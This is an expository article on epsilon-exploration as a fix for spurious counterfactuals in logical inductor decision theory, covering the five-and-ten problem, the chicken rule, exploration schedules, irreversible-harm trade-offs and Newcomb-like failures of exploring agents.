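# Epsilon-exploration in logical inductor decision theory

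## The five-and-ten problem and the value of actions never taken

Epsilon-exploration is a rule that makes an agent take each available action with at least some small probability ε, even if the action looks bad to it. Researchers have studied the rule as a repair for logical inductor decision theory (LIDT). An LIDT agent calculates the utility it should expect if it takes each action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. It gets the probabilities for this calculation from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what the agent itself will do. The calculation has no sound answer for an action that the agent is sure it will not take. A wrong answer can also last indefinitely, because the agent never takes the action and so never sees the result.

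The difficulty of evaluating actions never taken is older than logical inductors. Textbook decision theory treats the outcome as a function of the action, which suits an agent outside its environment, such as a person playing a video game. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the problems that arise when the agent is part of the environment it reasons about. Such an agent's decision is a fact about the world, which the agent may be able to deduce in advance. If it does, a counterfactual, meaning a claim about what would happen if the agent took an action it does not take, describes a situation that the agent's own knowledge rules out. If the agent is a known, deterministic program, that situation is logically impossible, and Soares and Fallenstein call claims about it "counterpossible" in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

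In the five-and-ten problem, the standard test case, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the 10. But suppose it has somehow become certain that it will take the 5, and it evaluates its options in the usual way, by conditional probability. The probability of B given A is P(B and A) divided by P(A). If A is "I take the 10", P(A) is 0, and so is P(B and A), which cannot be larger than P(A). The result is 0/0, which is compatible with any estimate of the value of taking the 10, including one low enough to justify taking the 5.

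### Proof-searching agents and Löb's theorem

An agent that searches for proofs avoids the division but has a worse version of the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two short programs. The universe, U, returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent, A, knows both programs' source code. It spends a fixed time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

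Given enough search time, the agent always takes the 5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to fall back on the 10. This follows from Löb's theorem for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. The theorem is that if PA proves "if P is provable then P is true", then PA proves P. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". The argument has five steps.

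1. Suppose that P is provable. A long enough search finds the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because U does return 5 when A returns 5.
3. The second half is true as well. A does not return 10, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then".
4. So P is true if it is provable. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves P.
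5. The agent's actual search turns up the proof, and the agent takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The sentence about the 10 is vacuously true because the agent takes the 5, so PA has proved nothing false. Searching longer does not help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. They use "spurious counterfactual" for the general pattern, in which a counterfactual wrongly marks an action as bad, so the agent avoids it and never gets the feedback that would correct the mistake.

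The example looks rigged because the agent takes the 5 on finding a proof and the 10 only by default, but a more even-handed agent can also take the 5. Such an agent accepts any proofs about the payoffs of the two actions and takes the better one, so its choice depends on the order of its search. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10 in this universe, where the genuine proofs are very short. In a universe that behaves identically but is harder to predict, the genuine proofs are longer, the spurious ones are hardly any longer, and the agent takes the 5 again. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) identifies the self-knowledge that the spurious proofs depend on. Two steps of the Löb derivation pass from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find that proof", and these steps are available only if the agent knows a good deal about its own search order. For instance, it has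 to know that a proof of "taking the 10 yields 0" would turn up before any proof that the 10 yields something else.

A common reply is that no real agent is certain of its own behaviour, if only because hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this often does not help. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can reproduce the whole argument within that 95%. Second, uncertainty that makes a counterfactual well defined need not make it reasonable. For example, suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then associate going right with being broken, which has many other bad consequences, and so it has a reason to keep going left that is unrelated to the right-hand path itself.

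In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short note from a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein attributes the problem to comparing actions to find the best one. Vladimir Slepnev's design makes this comparison by proving a payoff for every action and taking the action with the highest payoff. A design by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff instead takes an action only after proving that it achieves a fixed goal. If the goal is "utility of at least 7", this second design is a satisficer, an agent content with any option that is good enough, and it escapes the problem. When it proves that an action achieves the goal, it takes that action, so the condition in the "if" sentence is true and the sentence cannot hold vacuously. If its proof system is sound, it will therefore never prove that taking the 5 yields at least 7.

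Fallenstein's note shows that the problem can affect even agents that can seldom prove an action optimal, as is the case for realistic agents. Its example is a "meliorizer", an agent that has a fallback option and departs from it only if it proves that some other action does better. If the fallback is to take the 10, the agent may prove that the 5 yields 5 and the 10 yields 1, and so take the 5. The second claim is then vacuously true, because the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent in *Embedded Agency* has this structure. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) had already shown that such failures can actually occur, by constructing a specific agent that reasons its way to the bad action using a sound proof system.

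### The chicken rule

In the proof-based setting, the remedy is the chicken rule, which says that an agent that can prove it will not take an action must take that action immediately. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published the rule as the first step of an agent's algorithm and credited the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. Nesov said in the comments, and Slepnev confirmed, that Nesov had explicitly formulated the rule that April. Slepnev later posted a thought experiment about an agent with a halting oracle, an idealised device that can determine whether any given sentence has a proof, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much cleaner result there.

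The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, it takes that action. Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff. In the five-and-ten problem, the system proves from the universe's code alone that taking the 10 yields 10. Suppose it also proved that taking the 10 yields 0. Together, these statements imply that the agent does not take the 10, so the system would prove that too. The agent's first step would then make it take the 10, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system never proves a falsehood, so the spurious proof does not exist. The first step is therefore never triggered, and the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the 10.

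Benson-Tilsen obtained a partial converse. For agents that have a halting oracle and know their own search order, the choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the payoff that the agent searches for first for that action. The agent is guaranteed to choose the best action in every case if and only if it starts each action's search with an infinite payoff, or with the highest possible payoff where there is one. If the system could prove that the agent avoids an action, this search would immediately assign the action an unbeatable payoff and the agent would take it, so the search order is another form of the chicken rule. The rule has drawbacks, which appear later in the Troll Bridge problem.

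### A logical inductor that settles on the 5

Benson-Tilsen also noted that for an agent with probabilistic beliefs, the problem of spurious counterfactuals becomes the problem of conditioning on statements with probability 0. Logical inductors made it possible to study this problem for agents with limited computing time. Ordinary probability theory doesn't work for such agents because it requires anyone certain of the axioms to be equally certain of every theorem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces that requirement with a market that sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar on every mathematical sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%. A deductive process runs alongside the market and slowly publishes theorems as it proves them.

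A trader is a computable betting strategy that sees the price history and places orders each day. Suppose the market keeps pricing "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. The trader risks a limited sum until the deductive process publishes the theorem, then gains 50 cents every day after. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, calculated in every "plausible" world, is bounded below but not above over time. A world is plausible on a given day if its assignment of truth values is consistent with the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable one exists for every deductive process. Their construction pools the traders, limits each to a budget, and finds prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing.

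Using such a market to predict what follows from an action requires conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse with no loss if their condition turns out false. Traders can build these from ordinary shares. Let p be the market's conditional probability for B given A, which is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A. A trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells p shares of A, for a net cost of zero. If A is false, all the shares are worthless and the trader owes nothing. If A is true, the trader gains 1 − p when B is true and loses p when B is false.

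Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, applied the five-and-ten problem to an agent that uses a logical inductor. On each day n, the agent Aₙ uses that day's inductor prices to compare its expected utility conditional on Aₙ = 5 with that conditional on Aₙ = 10. It outputs 5 if the first is greater and 10 otherwise. The utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. Garrabrant argued that for some logical inductors the agent ends up taking the 5, although one would hope to prove that it ends up taking the 10.

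The construction gives one trader most of the market's money at the start. Every day this trader spends its wealth on conditional contracts that hold the expected utility of taking the 5 near 0.5 and that of taking the 10 near 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate and cost it nothing. Its bets about the 10 were very inaccurate, but they lapse because the agent did not take the 10. An opponent could buy 100 contracts at one cent each that pay a dollar if taking the 10 yields utility 1. The opponent would win 99 dollars if the agent took the 10, but because the agent takes the 5, the contracts lapse and the opponent gains nothing. The next day the wealthy trader has all its money back and makes the same bets again. This assumes that the deductive process settles the values of Aₙ and Uₙ in time for the following round. If it is slower, the trader can use the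 same strategy on a sparser sequence of days.

The market can keep misjudging the value of the 10 even though no trader can exploit it. *Logical Induction* proves a theorem called "provability induction": if an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, one for each day, the price of each day's theorem tends to 1, even if the proofs arrive much later. The sentences "if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" form such a sequence, so the price of their negation, "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ is not 1", tends to 0. But if the agent always takes the 5, the sentences "Aₙ is not 10" also form such a sequence, and the price of "Aₙ = 10" tends to 0 too. The conditional probability is a ratio of these two vanishing prices, and the theorem does not fix its limit. If "Aₙ = 10" has a price of a tenth of a cent, and nearly all of that comes from worlds where the 10 yields nothing, the market is almost perfectly accurate about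 every sentence and still puts the value of the 10 near 0. This is the 0/0 of the original problem, reached in the limit. When the price of the condition is exactly 0, Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional probability to 1 by convention, which makes "the utility is 0" and "the utility is 1" both certain. They chose the convention to simplify their proofs and say that readers may ignore such cases.

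### Objections to the construction

The example's weak point is that the payoff of taking the 10 is easy to prove. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Slepnev remarked that agents with a halting oracle can do without even the chicken rule, and suggested that this obstacle comes from the approximation rather than from what is being approximated. Sam Eisenstat agreed that ideas about provability deal with this instance. A logical inductor will handle Garrabrant's version correctly if its prices respect propositional logic and it gives probability 1 to whatever the deductive process has already proved. "If Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" follows immediately from the definition of the utility. Once it has probability 1, the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" equals the price of "Aₙ = 10". As long as these prices are above 0, the conditional probability is exactly 1 however small they are, and traders cannot lower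 it by betting.

The wealthy trader may not keep control even under the original algorithm. The algorithm's budgeting rule scales down a trader's order only as far as needed to stop the trader from overspending in any plausible world. An order that loses money in no plausible world goes through at full size, however poor the trader is. Suppose a proof that the 10 pays 1 has appeared by day n. From then on, the agent gets utility 1 in every plausible world where it takes the 10. A trader with a single dollar can therefore bet on that payoff without risk and order as many contracts as it has time to write down. The wealthy trader, betting against this payoff, would lose in any world where the agent takes the 10. Those worlds are still plausible before the decision, so the rule caps the wealthy trader's orders at its budget. The small trader outbids it, the expected utility of the 10 rises towards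 1, and the agent takes the 10. Garrabrant's construction relied on no other trader having enough wealth to shift the expectations much, but the budgeting rule lets the small trader shift them without much wealth.

This argument, like Eisenstat's, works only if the deductive process publishes the theorem about day n's payoff by day n. If the theorem comes later, the small trader's order is risky on day n, and the budgeting rule shrinks it to almost nothing. The agent's choice between the bills may then depend on an incidental detail, the order in which theorems are published.

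Eisenstat did not think the provability fix solved the problem. Logical inductors were meant to handle decisions where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an action yields and has to generalise from experience. Garrabrant's example does not require such generalisation, and Eisenstat called it "more of an illustration". Suppose instead that the payoff of the second bill on day n is the output of a program that takes far longer than a day to run. The agent cannot prove the payoff in time, so it has to go by how similar choices turned out before. If it has always taken the first bill, it has no experience of taking the second. Traders with good theories about the second bill have therefore never profited from them, and the trader with the bad theory has never lost money on it.

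Another commenter, William_S, asked whether a single dominant trader was representative of the difficulty, and whether the market could be repaired without changing the agent's behaviour. William_S proposed bringing in well-funded traders before each decision, who would bet on every action until the market gave each at least probability ε, forcing the problematic trader to lose its wealth. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to resort to something like worst-case analysis. Eisenstat expected the problems found this way to correspond to real ones, but called the question difficult. Eisenstat also did not see how the proposed repair could work. The bad trader deals in conditional contracts, which are cancelled whenever the agent does not take the 10, whatever probability the market gave to its doing so. The trader can lose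 money on them only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, which epsilon-exploration forces it to do.

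## How exploration steps work and how often they must happen

Garrabrant adds two clauses to the agent that gets stuck on the 5, which the agent checks before comparing expected utilities. On day n, the agent goes through the following list and stops at the first clause that applies.

1. If the market's probability for "Aₙ = 5" is below ε, take the 5.
2. If the market's probability for "Aₙ = 10" is below ε, take the 10.
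3. If the expected utility conditional on taking the 5 is higher than that conditional on taking the 10, take the 5.
4. Otherwise, take the 10.

Clauses 1 and 2 produce the exploration steps. They are the counterpart of the chicken rule, but they apply when the agent is nearly sure it will not take an action, rather than when it can prove it will not. Unlike the chicken rule, which never has to fire in a sound proof system, these clauses do fire, and the agent then takes the action it had neglected.

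### Self-prediction in place of a coin

The rule makes the agent explore without randomness, by going against the market's predictions of its own behaviour. The simplest case is a program that goes left if the market's probability that it will go left is below 1/2, and otherwise goes right. Suppose the market priced "left" above 60 cents on infinitely many days. The program would go right on all of them, so a trader could buy "right" for less than 40 cents each time and collect a dollar. No logical inductor allows a trader to do that forever. The same argument rules out prices that keep rising above any fixed level over 50 cents or falling below any fixed level under 50 cents, so the price converges to 1/2. If the program uses a threshold p instead of 1/2, the price converges to p.

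Garrabrant and colleagues prove this as a theorem they call "paradox resistance", which covers any sequence of sentences that are true exactly when the market prices them below p. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) illustrates it with a friend who can read your beliefs with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you grow confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if you grow confident that it is false, it becomes true. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show it above or below that value. Traders are in the same position because their orders must vary continuously with the price, so none of them can switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly p.

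To the traders, the program's choice is therefore as unpredictable as the toss of a biased coin. Unlike with a real coin, though, the share of days on which the program goes left need not converge to p. It has to come arbitrarily close to p again and again, but in between the program may go left for very long stretches, as long as no trader could have foreseen them.

### What the rule guarantees and what it costs

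Suppose the wealthy trader has driven the expected utility of taking the 10 down to 0. If the agent never took the 10 again, clause 2 would never apply, so the price of "Aₙ = 10" would have to be at least ε every day. Another trader could then sell a share at that price every day and never have to pay out, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. So the agent takes the 10 infinitely often. Each time it does, the contracts conditional on the 10 come due instead of lapsing, and the wealthy trader loses money on them. Its finite wealth can't cover these losses forever.

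The rule also prevents the 0/0 ratio. The agent reaches clause 3 only on days when both actions have a price of at least ε, so the denominator can't shrink to 0. The two estimates therefore converge to 0.5 and 1, and clause 3 eventually stops applying. From then on the agent takes the 5 only when clause 1 forces it to, so "Aₙ = 5" is true exactly when its price is below ε.

Garrabrant concludes that the agent takes the 10 on all but a proportion ε of days. The exact guarantee is that the lower density of taking the 5 is at most ε. This means that, as N grows, the share of the first N days on which the agent takes the 5 is repeatedly at or below ε, or comes arbitrarily close to it. The share may stay higher for long periods in between, because the frequencies of a self-predicting program need not converge.

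If the share settles at ε = 0.01, the agent's average utility is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. Learning cannot reduce the 0.005 loss. A smaller ε reduces it but makes the estimates worse. *Musings on Exploration* (Appel, 2018) cites a theorem that, for estimators with limited computing time, the error in a conditional estimate grows as the probability of the condition shrinks. For example, dividing by a probability of 0.01 multiplies a small error by 100.

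### How fast exploration can fade

An agent whose exploration faded away would lose nothing to it in the long run, but the exploration must fade without letting the wealthy trader regain its power. For now, we can assume that the agent explores with probability εₙ on day n. The trader is sure to go broke only if the agent explores infinitely often. If exploration on each day is independent of the other days, this requires the probabilities to add up to infinity.

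If the agent explores with a constant probability ε each day, the sum of these probabilities grows without limit, but the agent never gets any closer to acting optimally. If the probability on day n is εₙ = 2⁻ⁿ, the sum is only 1, so the agent explores about once in total, and a rich enough trader survives. The schedule εₙ = 1/n seems to avoid both problems, because its sum grows without limit, though slowly (it reaches about 14 after a million days), while the share of days spent exploring falls to zero.

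A trader can get around this schedule by making its misleading bets only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The exploration probabilities on those days are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 2. The trader therefore loses money about twice and can then mislead the agent on every later power of 2. These days make up a share of all days that shrinks toward zero, but the important decisions could fall on them.

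Under the deterministic rule, the agent might never explore on such days. Three traders who act only on a very sparse set of days can cause this. The first has almost all the money and holds the expected utility of the neglected action at 0. The second buys shares in "the agent takes the neglected action" to keep their price just above the exploration threshold. These shares turn out worthless, but the thresholds on those days add up to a small sum, so the loss is bounded. The third holds the expected utility of the other action slightly above 0. The exploration clause never fires, so the agent never tests the bets on the neglected action's utility. This works against any threshold that falls to zero and is quick to compute, because traders can then find days that are sparse enough.

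Garrabrant's remedy, density-zero exploration, is to explore infinitely often on every set of days that a trader could pick out. Traders are efficient programs, so only efficiently computable sets matter. Give every such set X a positive weight p(X), so that the weights add up to 1. Let Xₙ be 1/k if day n is the kth day in X, and 0 if day n is not in X. The probability of exploring on day n is then the weighted sum

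εₙ = Σ p(X) · Xₙ, taken over all efficiently computable sets X.

This schedule explores often enough on any infinite set X. On the kth day of X, the exploration probability is at least p(X)/k, and these lower bounds add up to p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite however small p(X) is. The exploration probability εₙ also tends to zero. For any small δ, finitely many of the sets carry all but δ of the weight. The rest together contribute at most δ on any day, since Xₙ is never above 1, and the contribution of the finitely many sets falls to zero, so εₙ eventually drops below 2δ.

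If the powers of 2 from 2 upwards have weight 0.1, the agent explores on day 1,024, the tenth of them, with probability at least 0.01, compared with about 0.001 under the 1/n schedule. On day 2¹⁰⁰, the probabilities are at least 0.001 and about 10⁻³⁰. The guarantee still takes effect very slowly, since the expected number of explorations from this term alone reaches 1 only at about the 12,000th power of 2.

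The schedule is computable, but it cannot be efficiently computable. If it were, a trader could go through the days in order and select one each time εₙ had fallen below the next term of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The selected days would form an efficiently computable set on which the exploration probabilities had a finite sum, which the schedule does not allow. An agent that explores in this way therefore needs more computing time than the traders it guards against.

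For a deterministic agent, it remains to show that the exploration clause fires infinitely often on each set X of days. The obvious proof uses a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores today" on the days in X. If the agent explored on only finitely many of those days, the trader would collect an infinite sum and pay out a finite one. In March 2018 Appel found a gap in this proof. If the market learns only much later whether the agent explored, a trader that keeps selling in the meantime has possible debts that grow without limit. A trader that waits for each result before selling again trades on only a few of the days, and the shrinking prices on those days may add up to a finite sum. Most theorems about logical inductors still hold despite such delays, because the trader's opportunity does not shrink however long it waits.

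Appel still strongly expected the result to hold, and later added an update withdrawing the objection. A computable bound on the delay is enough, meaning that the market always learns what happened on day n by day f(n), where f(n) can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). X then has a sparser subset B in which each day's result arrives before the next day in B. B is also efficiently computable, so the schedule contains a term for it, and the exploration probabilities on B alone add up to infinity. The trader sells only on days in B, so it never has more than one sale outstanding. Exploration therefore happens infinitely often on B, and hence on X.

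### Irreversible harm

These schedules keep the losses from exploration small only if a bad action loses no more than one day's utility. The "obvious problem" with the rule, according to Garrabrant, is that a bad action taken with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. Suppose one action permanently destroys all value. An agent that takes it as an exploration step with probability 0.01 each day has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 days. If the probability is 1/n from day 2 onwards, the chance of surviving to day N is exactly 1/N. If it is 2⁻ⁿ, the agent has a 29% chance of surviving forever. The agent has a chance of surviving forever only if the exploration probabilities have a finite sum, but then a rich enough trader can survive too, so no schedule protects against both the trader and the fatal action.

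Reinforcement learning agents, which choose actions and learn from the rewards, face the same conflict. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as is still possible from wherever it has ended up. This is a weak requirement, since an agent in a trap meets it by making the best of the trap. They prove that, with probability 1, an asymptotically optimal agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, where "incapacitated" means that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself.

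Their proof starts from a learner that tries some course of action only finitely often. Some computable environment matches everything the learner has seen, but would give it maximal reward forever if it tried that course once more. A learner that must do well in every computable environment cannot ignore this one, so it has to keep trying everything, including actions that destroy it. The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues also note that exploring with probability 1/t at step t can miss effects that are visible only once every 2ᵗ steps, the same weakness that the trader on powers of 2 exploits.

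AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show how this happens in an example with an agent of this kind. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other has a 50% chance of always giving 0; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With future rewards discounted by 10% a step, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up for good. It may be wrong to give up, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given the consequences of endless exploration.

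### Whether an agent would keep its exploration step

In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel argues that agents should have no exploration steps at all, and lists actions that nobody should take just to explore, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. Appel expects any agent with an exploration step to remove it by self-modification as it matures. AIXI, for example, always expects its policy to do better than the same policy with exploration added. On this view, an agent should explore only when it believes that an action is not a trap and that the value of the information will outweigh the temporary loss. LIDT cannot represent this reasoning, because it scores each round separately.

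Appel concedes that AIXI has a failure much like the one the wealthy trader causes. With an unlucky prior, AIXI may be convinced that departing from one particular string of actions leads to hell, and so never depart from it. Appel's remedy comes from *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the agent can hand any choice to an advisor who knows the environment and the goal. The agent would defer whenever it suspected a trap, and would defer less often as it learned. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for an agent that explores only by letting a mentor act. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. Both proposals require a trustworthy advisor or mentor.

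One commenter on Appel's post replied that most of the exploration an agent learns from need not happen in its own lifetime. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ can simulate one of size 10⁹⁹⁹ facing the five-and-ten problem and learn from its actions. Each agent then has some chance of exploring disastrously, but few will. Appel answered that the standard rule still prescribes infinitely many exploration steps, so the agent would learn faster without exploring any less. Another comment questioned whether AIXI's way of weighing risks is a practical substitute for exploration, since the best policy under a given set of beliefs is generally harder to compute than a policy that explores.

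A commenter also doubted that agents would delete the exploration step, arguing that an agent would keep exploration if it was useful and the agent could recognise this. For instance, an agent with the chicken rule could see that without the rule it would lose its ability to reason about actions it does not take. The commenter added that known results about self-modification in purely logical settings depend heavily on Löb's theorem, which fails if "provable" is replaced with "has probability at least 0.95", so exploration might turn out differently.

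Appel's argument from AIXI does not carry over directly to LIDT. AIXI treats its actions as inputs to the environment, so it has an estimate for every action, even those it never takes. An LIDT agent's estimates for neglected actions are only as good as its exploration. If it deleted the exploration step, it would lose the evidence it needs to judge whether the deletion was a mistake. An agent that cared about later rounds would have reason to weigh that loss against the risk of a fatal exploration step, but neither Appel nor the commenters show which is greater.

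In a July 2020 talk, Garrabrant presented the exploration rule as one of several algorithms built on self-prediction. A listener, Ben Pace, suggested that it was awful to get accurate beliefs by adding an odd rule about things the agent would probably never do. Garrabrant agreed that it was "pretty awful", but pointed out that the agent would do those things with probability ε. Garrabrant still thought exploration was "the best thing we have right now" for dealing with spurious counterfactuals. Another listener mentioned Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. This also means trying everything, and Cohen and colleagues show that it is one of the methods that end in destruction or incapacity.

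### Testing options by auction

A later theory gets an agent to try neglected options without an exploration clause. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces bets about actions with hypotheses that each recommend an option and promise a reward for it. The hypotheses compete in an auction for each decision. Each bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less, and the agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent actually gets. Each hypothesis also receives a small daily allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) on day n for hypothesis i. Each one's allowance adds up to infinity over time, while the total paid out per day falls to zero. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects will therefore eventually be able to afford a test.

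In the five-and-ten problem, some hypothesis recommends the 10 and promises 1. Once it has saved enough to bid 1, it wins, gets its money back and can bid again. The agent's average utility tends to 1, so exploring does not lower its long-run average. No hypothesis can play the role of the wealthy trader, because one that promises 0 for the 10 only makes a low bid and cannot stop another from making a high one. The trick with powers of 2 also fails, because hypotheses collect their allowance every day and can save it. A hypothesis that makes promises only on powers of 2 has therefore received an amount roughly proportional to the number of such days so far.

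Oesterheld and colleagues accept that random exploration would also deal with Garrabrant's problem, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to require it, since an agent might have no source of randomness independent of its environment. They use the promises instead. An agent that tested a good policy only on days when every option was poor might wrongly conclude that the policy was bad, so their agent compares each result with what the hypothesis promised for that day. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build agents that meet their criterion.

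The theory's agents are no safer from irreversible harm. The theory covers only the reward from the current decision, and it requires infinitely many tests of any hypothesis that infinitely often promises more reward than the agent expects. A hypothesis that recommends a fatal action and promises the highest possible reward will eventually win an auction, unless the agent already expects that reward.

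## When an unpredictable action has different consequences from a habitual one

Exploration can mislead an agent even where no action is dangerous and exploring sacrifices little utility. Garrabrant considered this a larger problem than irreversible harm. An agent with exploration steps can take the same action either because it has the highest expected utility or because the exploration clause fired. The two cases may differ trivially, for example in how long the computation runs, but they also differ in how well others can predict the action, which matters whenever the payoff depends on a prediction. An exploration step shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, but the agent uses this evidence to decide whether to take the action routinely, when others will expect it.

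### A reward for being predictable

Garrabrant illustrates the problem by giving the same agent, exploration clauses included, a different utility:

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

Here Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is the market's probability on day n that the agent takes the 5. The agent gains a little by taking the 10 and much more when Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is high. This is essentially Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum in an open box. In Garrabrant's version the predictor is the agent's own market, so it has no information that the agent lacks.

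Let ε be 0.01. If the agent mostly takes the 10, the price of "Aₙ = 5" is about 0.01, and the agent gets (10 + 1)/1000 = 0.011 on an ordinary day. If it mostly takes the 5, the price is about 0.99 and it gets (5 + 99)/1000 = 0.104, over nine times as much. The market cannot predict when the agent will explore, so the price is the same on exploration days as on other days. When it explores, an agent that mostly takes the 5 gets (10 + 99)/1000 = 0.109, 0.005 more than usual, and an agent that mostly takes the 10 gets (5 + 1)/1000 = 0.006, 0.005 less than usual. The agent nevertheless learns to take the 10, because with either habit it gets more on the days when it takes the 10.

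The agent's calculation leads to the same result. The agent can look up the price before acting, so the price enters both conditional expectations as the same constant, and the expectation for taking the 10 is always 0.005 higher. Taking the 5 would have the higher expectation only if it raised the price by more than 5 percentage points. A change of habit raises the price by 98 points, but a single exploration step does not raise it at all.

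The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent's opponent has similar computing power and tries to imitate it. The opponent estimates the probability q that the agent will cooperate, then cooperates with that probability. The agent therefore expects 2q from cooperating and 2q + 1 from defecting. If it usually cooperates, q is near 1 and it gets about 2 per round, but its occasional defections earn about 3 because the opponent doesn't predict them. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to predict this, and both end up with about 1. The agent sees the opponent cooperate less over time, but treats this as independent of its own action in any one round.

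This failure is surprising because LIDT is a form of evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about everything correlated with it. Philosophers often cite that theory as a reason to cooperate with someone who thinks as you do. But exploration removes the correlation from the agent's data. The failure would not occur against an exact copy, because two identical deterministic programs in identical situations explore on the same days. If the agent explored by defecting, its copy would defect too, so the agent would get 1 instead of 2 and go on cooperating.

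### Why exploration has to be a surprise

Demski and Garrabrant explain why exploration has to be unpredictable, at least to the agent itself, so letting others foresee it may not avoid the problem. Their cosmic-ray example showed that some uncertainty about one's own action is not enough to produce realistic counterfactuals. An agent can learn them if it explores and plays similar games often enough, though a complication arises when none of its hypotheses describes the true environment.

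If the agent could foresee its exploration steps, it would know on all other days that it was not about to explore, so it could again be certain of its action and the original problem would return. It could also treat exploration days as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary days. Exploration may be the only source of data about some actions, so the method works only if the agent has to apply that data to its ordinary decisions. But in Garrabrant's example, this is the step that goes wrong.

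Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a job interview. In a world of agents that explore, one of them applies to be a security guard. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal, and either judges character very well or can read the agent's source code. Stealing may work very well as an exploration step, because the interviewer may fail to predict it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. Stealing as a normal action is a bad idea, because the interviewer would see that the agent was untrustworthy. But an agent that has stolen only while exploring has no evidence that stealing normally would turn out badly.

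Demski and Garrabrant conclude that exploration seems to solve the problem of self-knowledge "in many cases", but "does not seem to get things exactly right". An agent needs exploration to be guaranteed to learn realistic counterfactuals, but it still gets some of them wrong when it explores. These failures seem to involve another part of the environment that behaves like the agent, such as a similar agent or a good simulation. One idea is to treat exact copies as fully under the agent's control, and to let this control fall off sharply for agents that resemble it less. They leave open how such a rule would work.

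### A predictor that foresees the exploration

The Newcomb-like difficulty disappears if the predictor can foresee the agent's exploration steps even though the agent cannot. If the prediction in Garrabrant's utility were always correct, exploring by taking the 5 would give (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105, and taking the 10 would give 0.010. The agent would learn from experience to favour the 5, which is the better habit.

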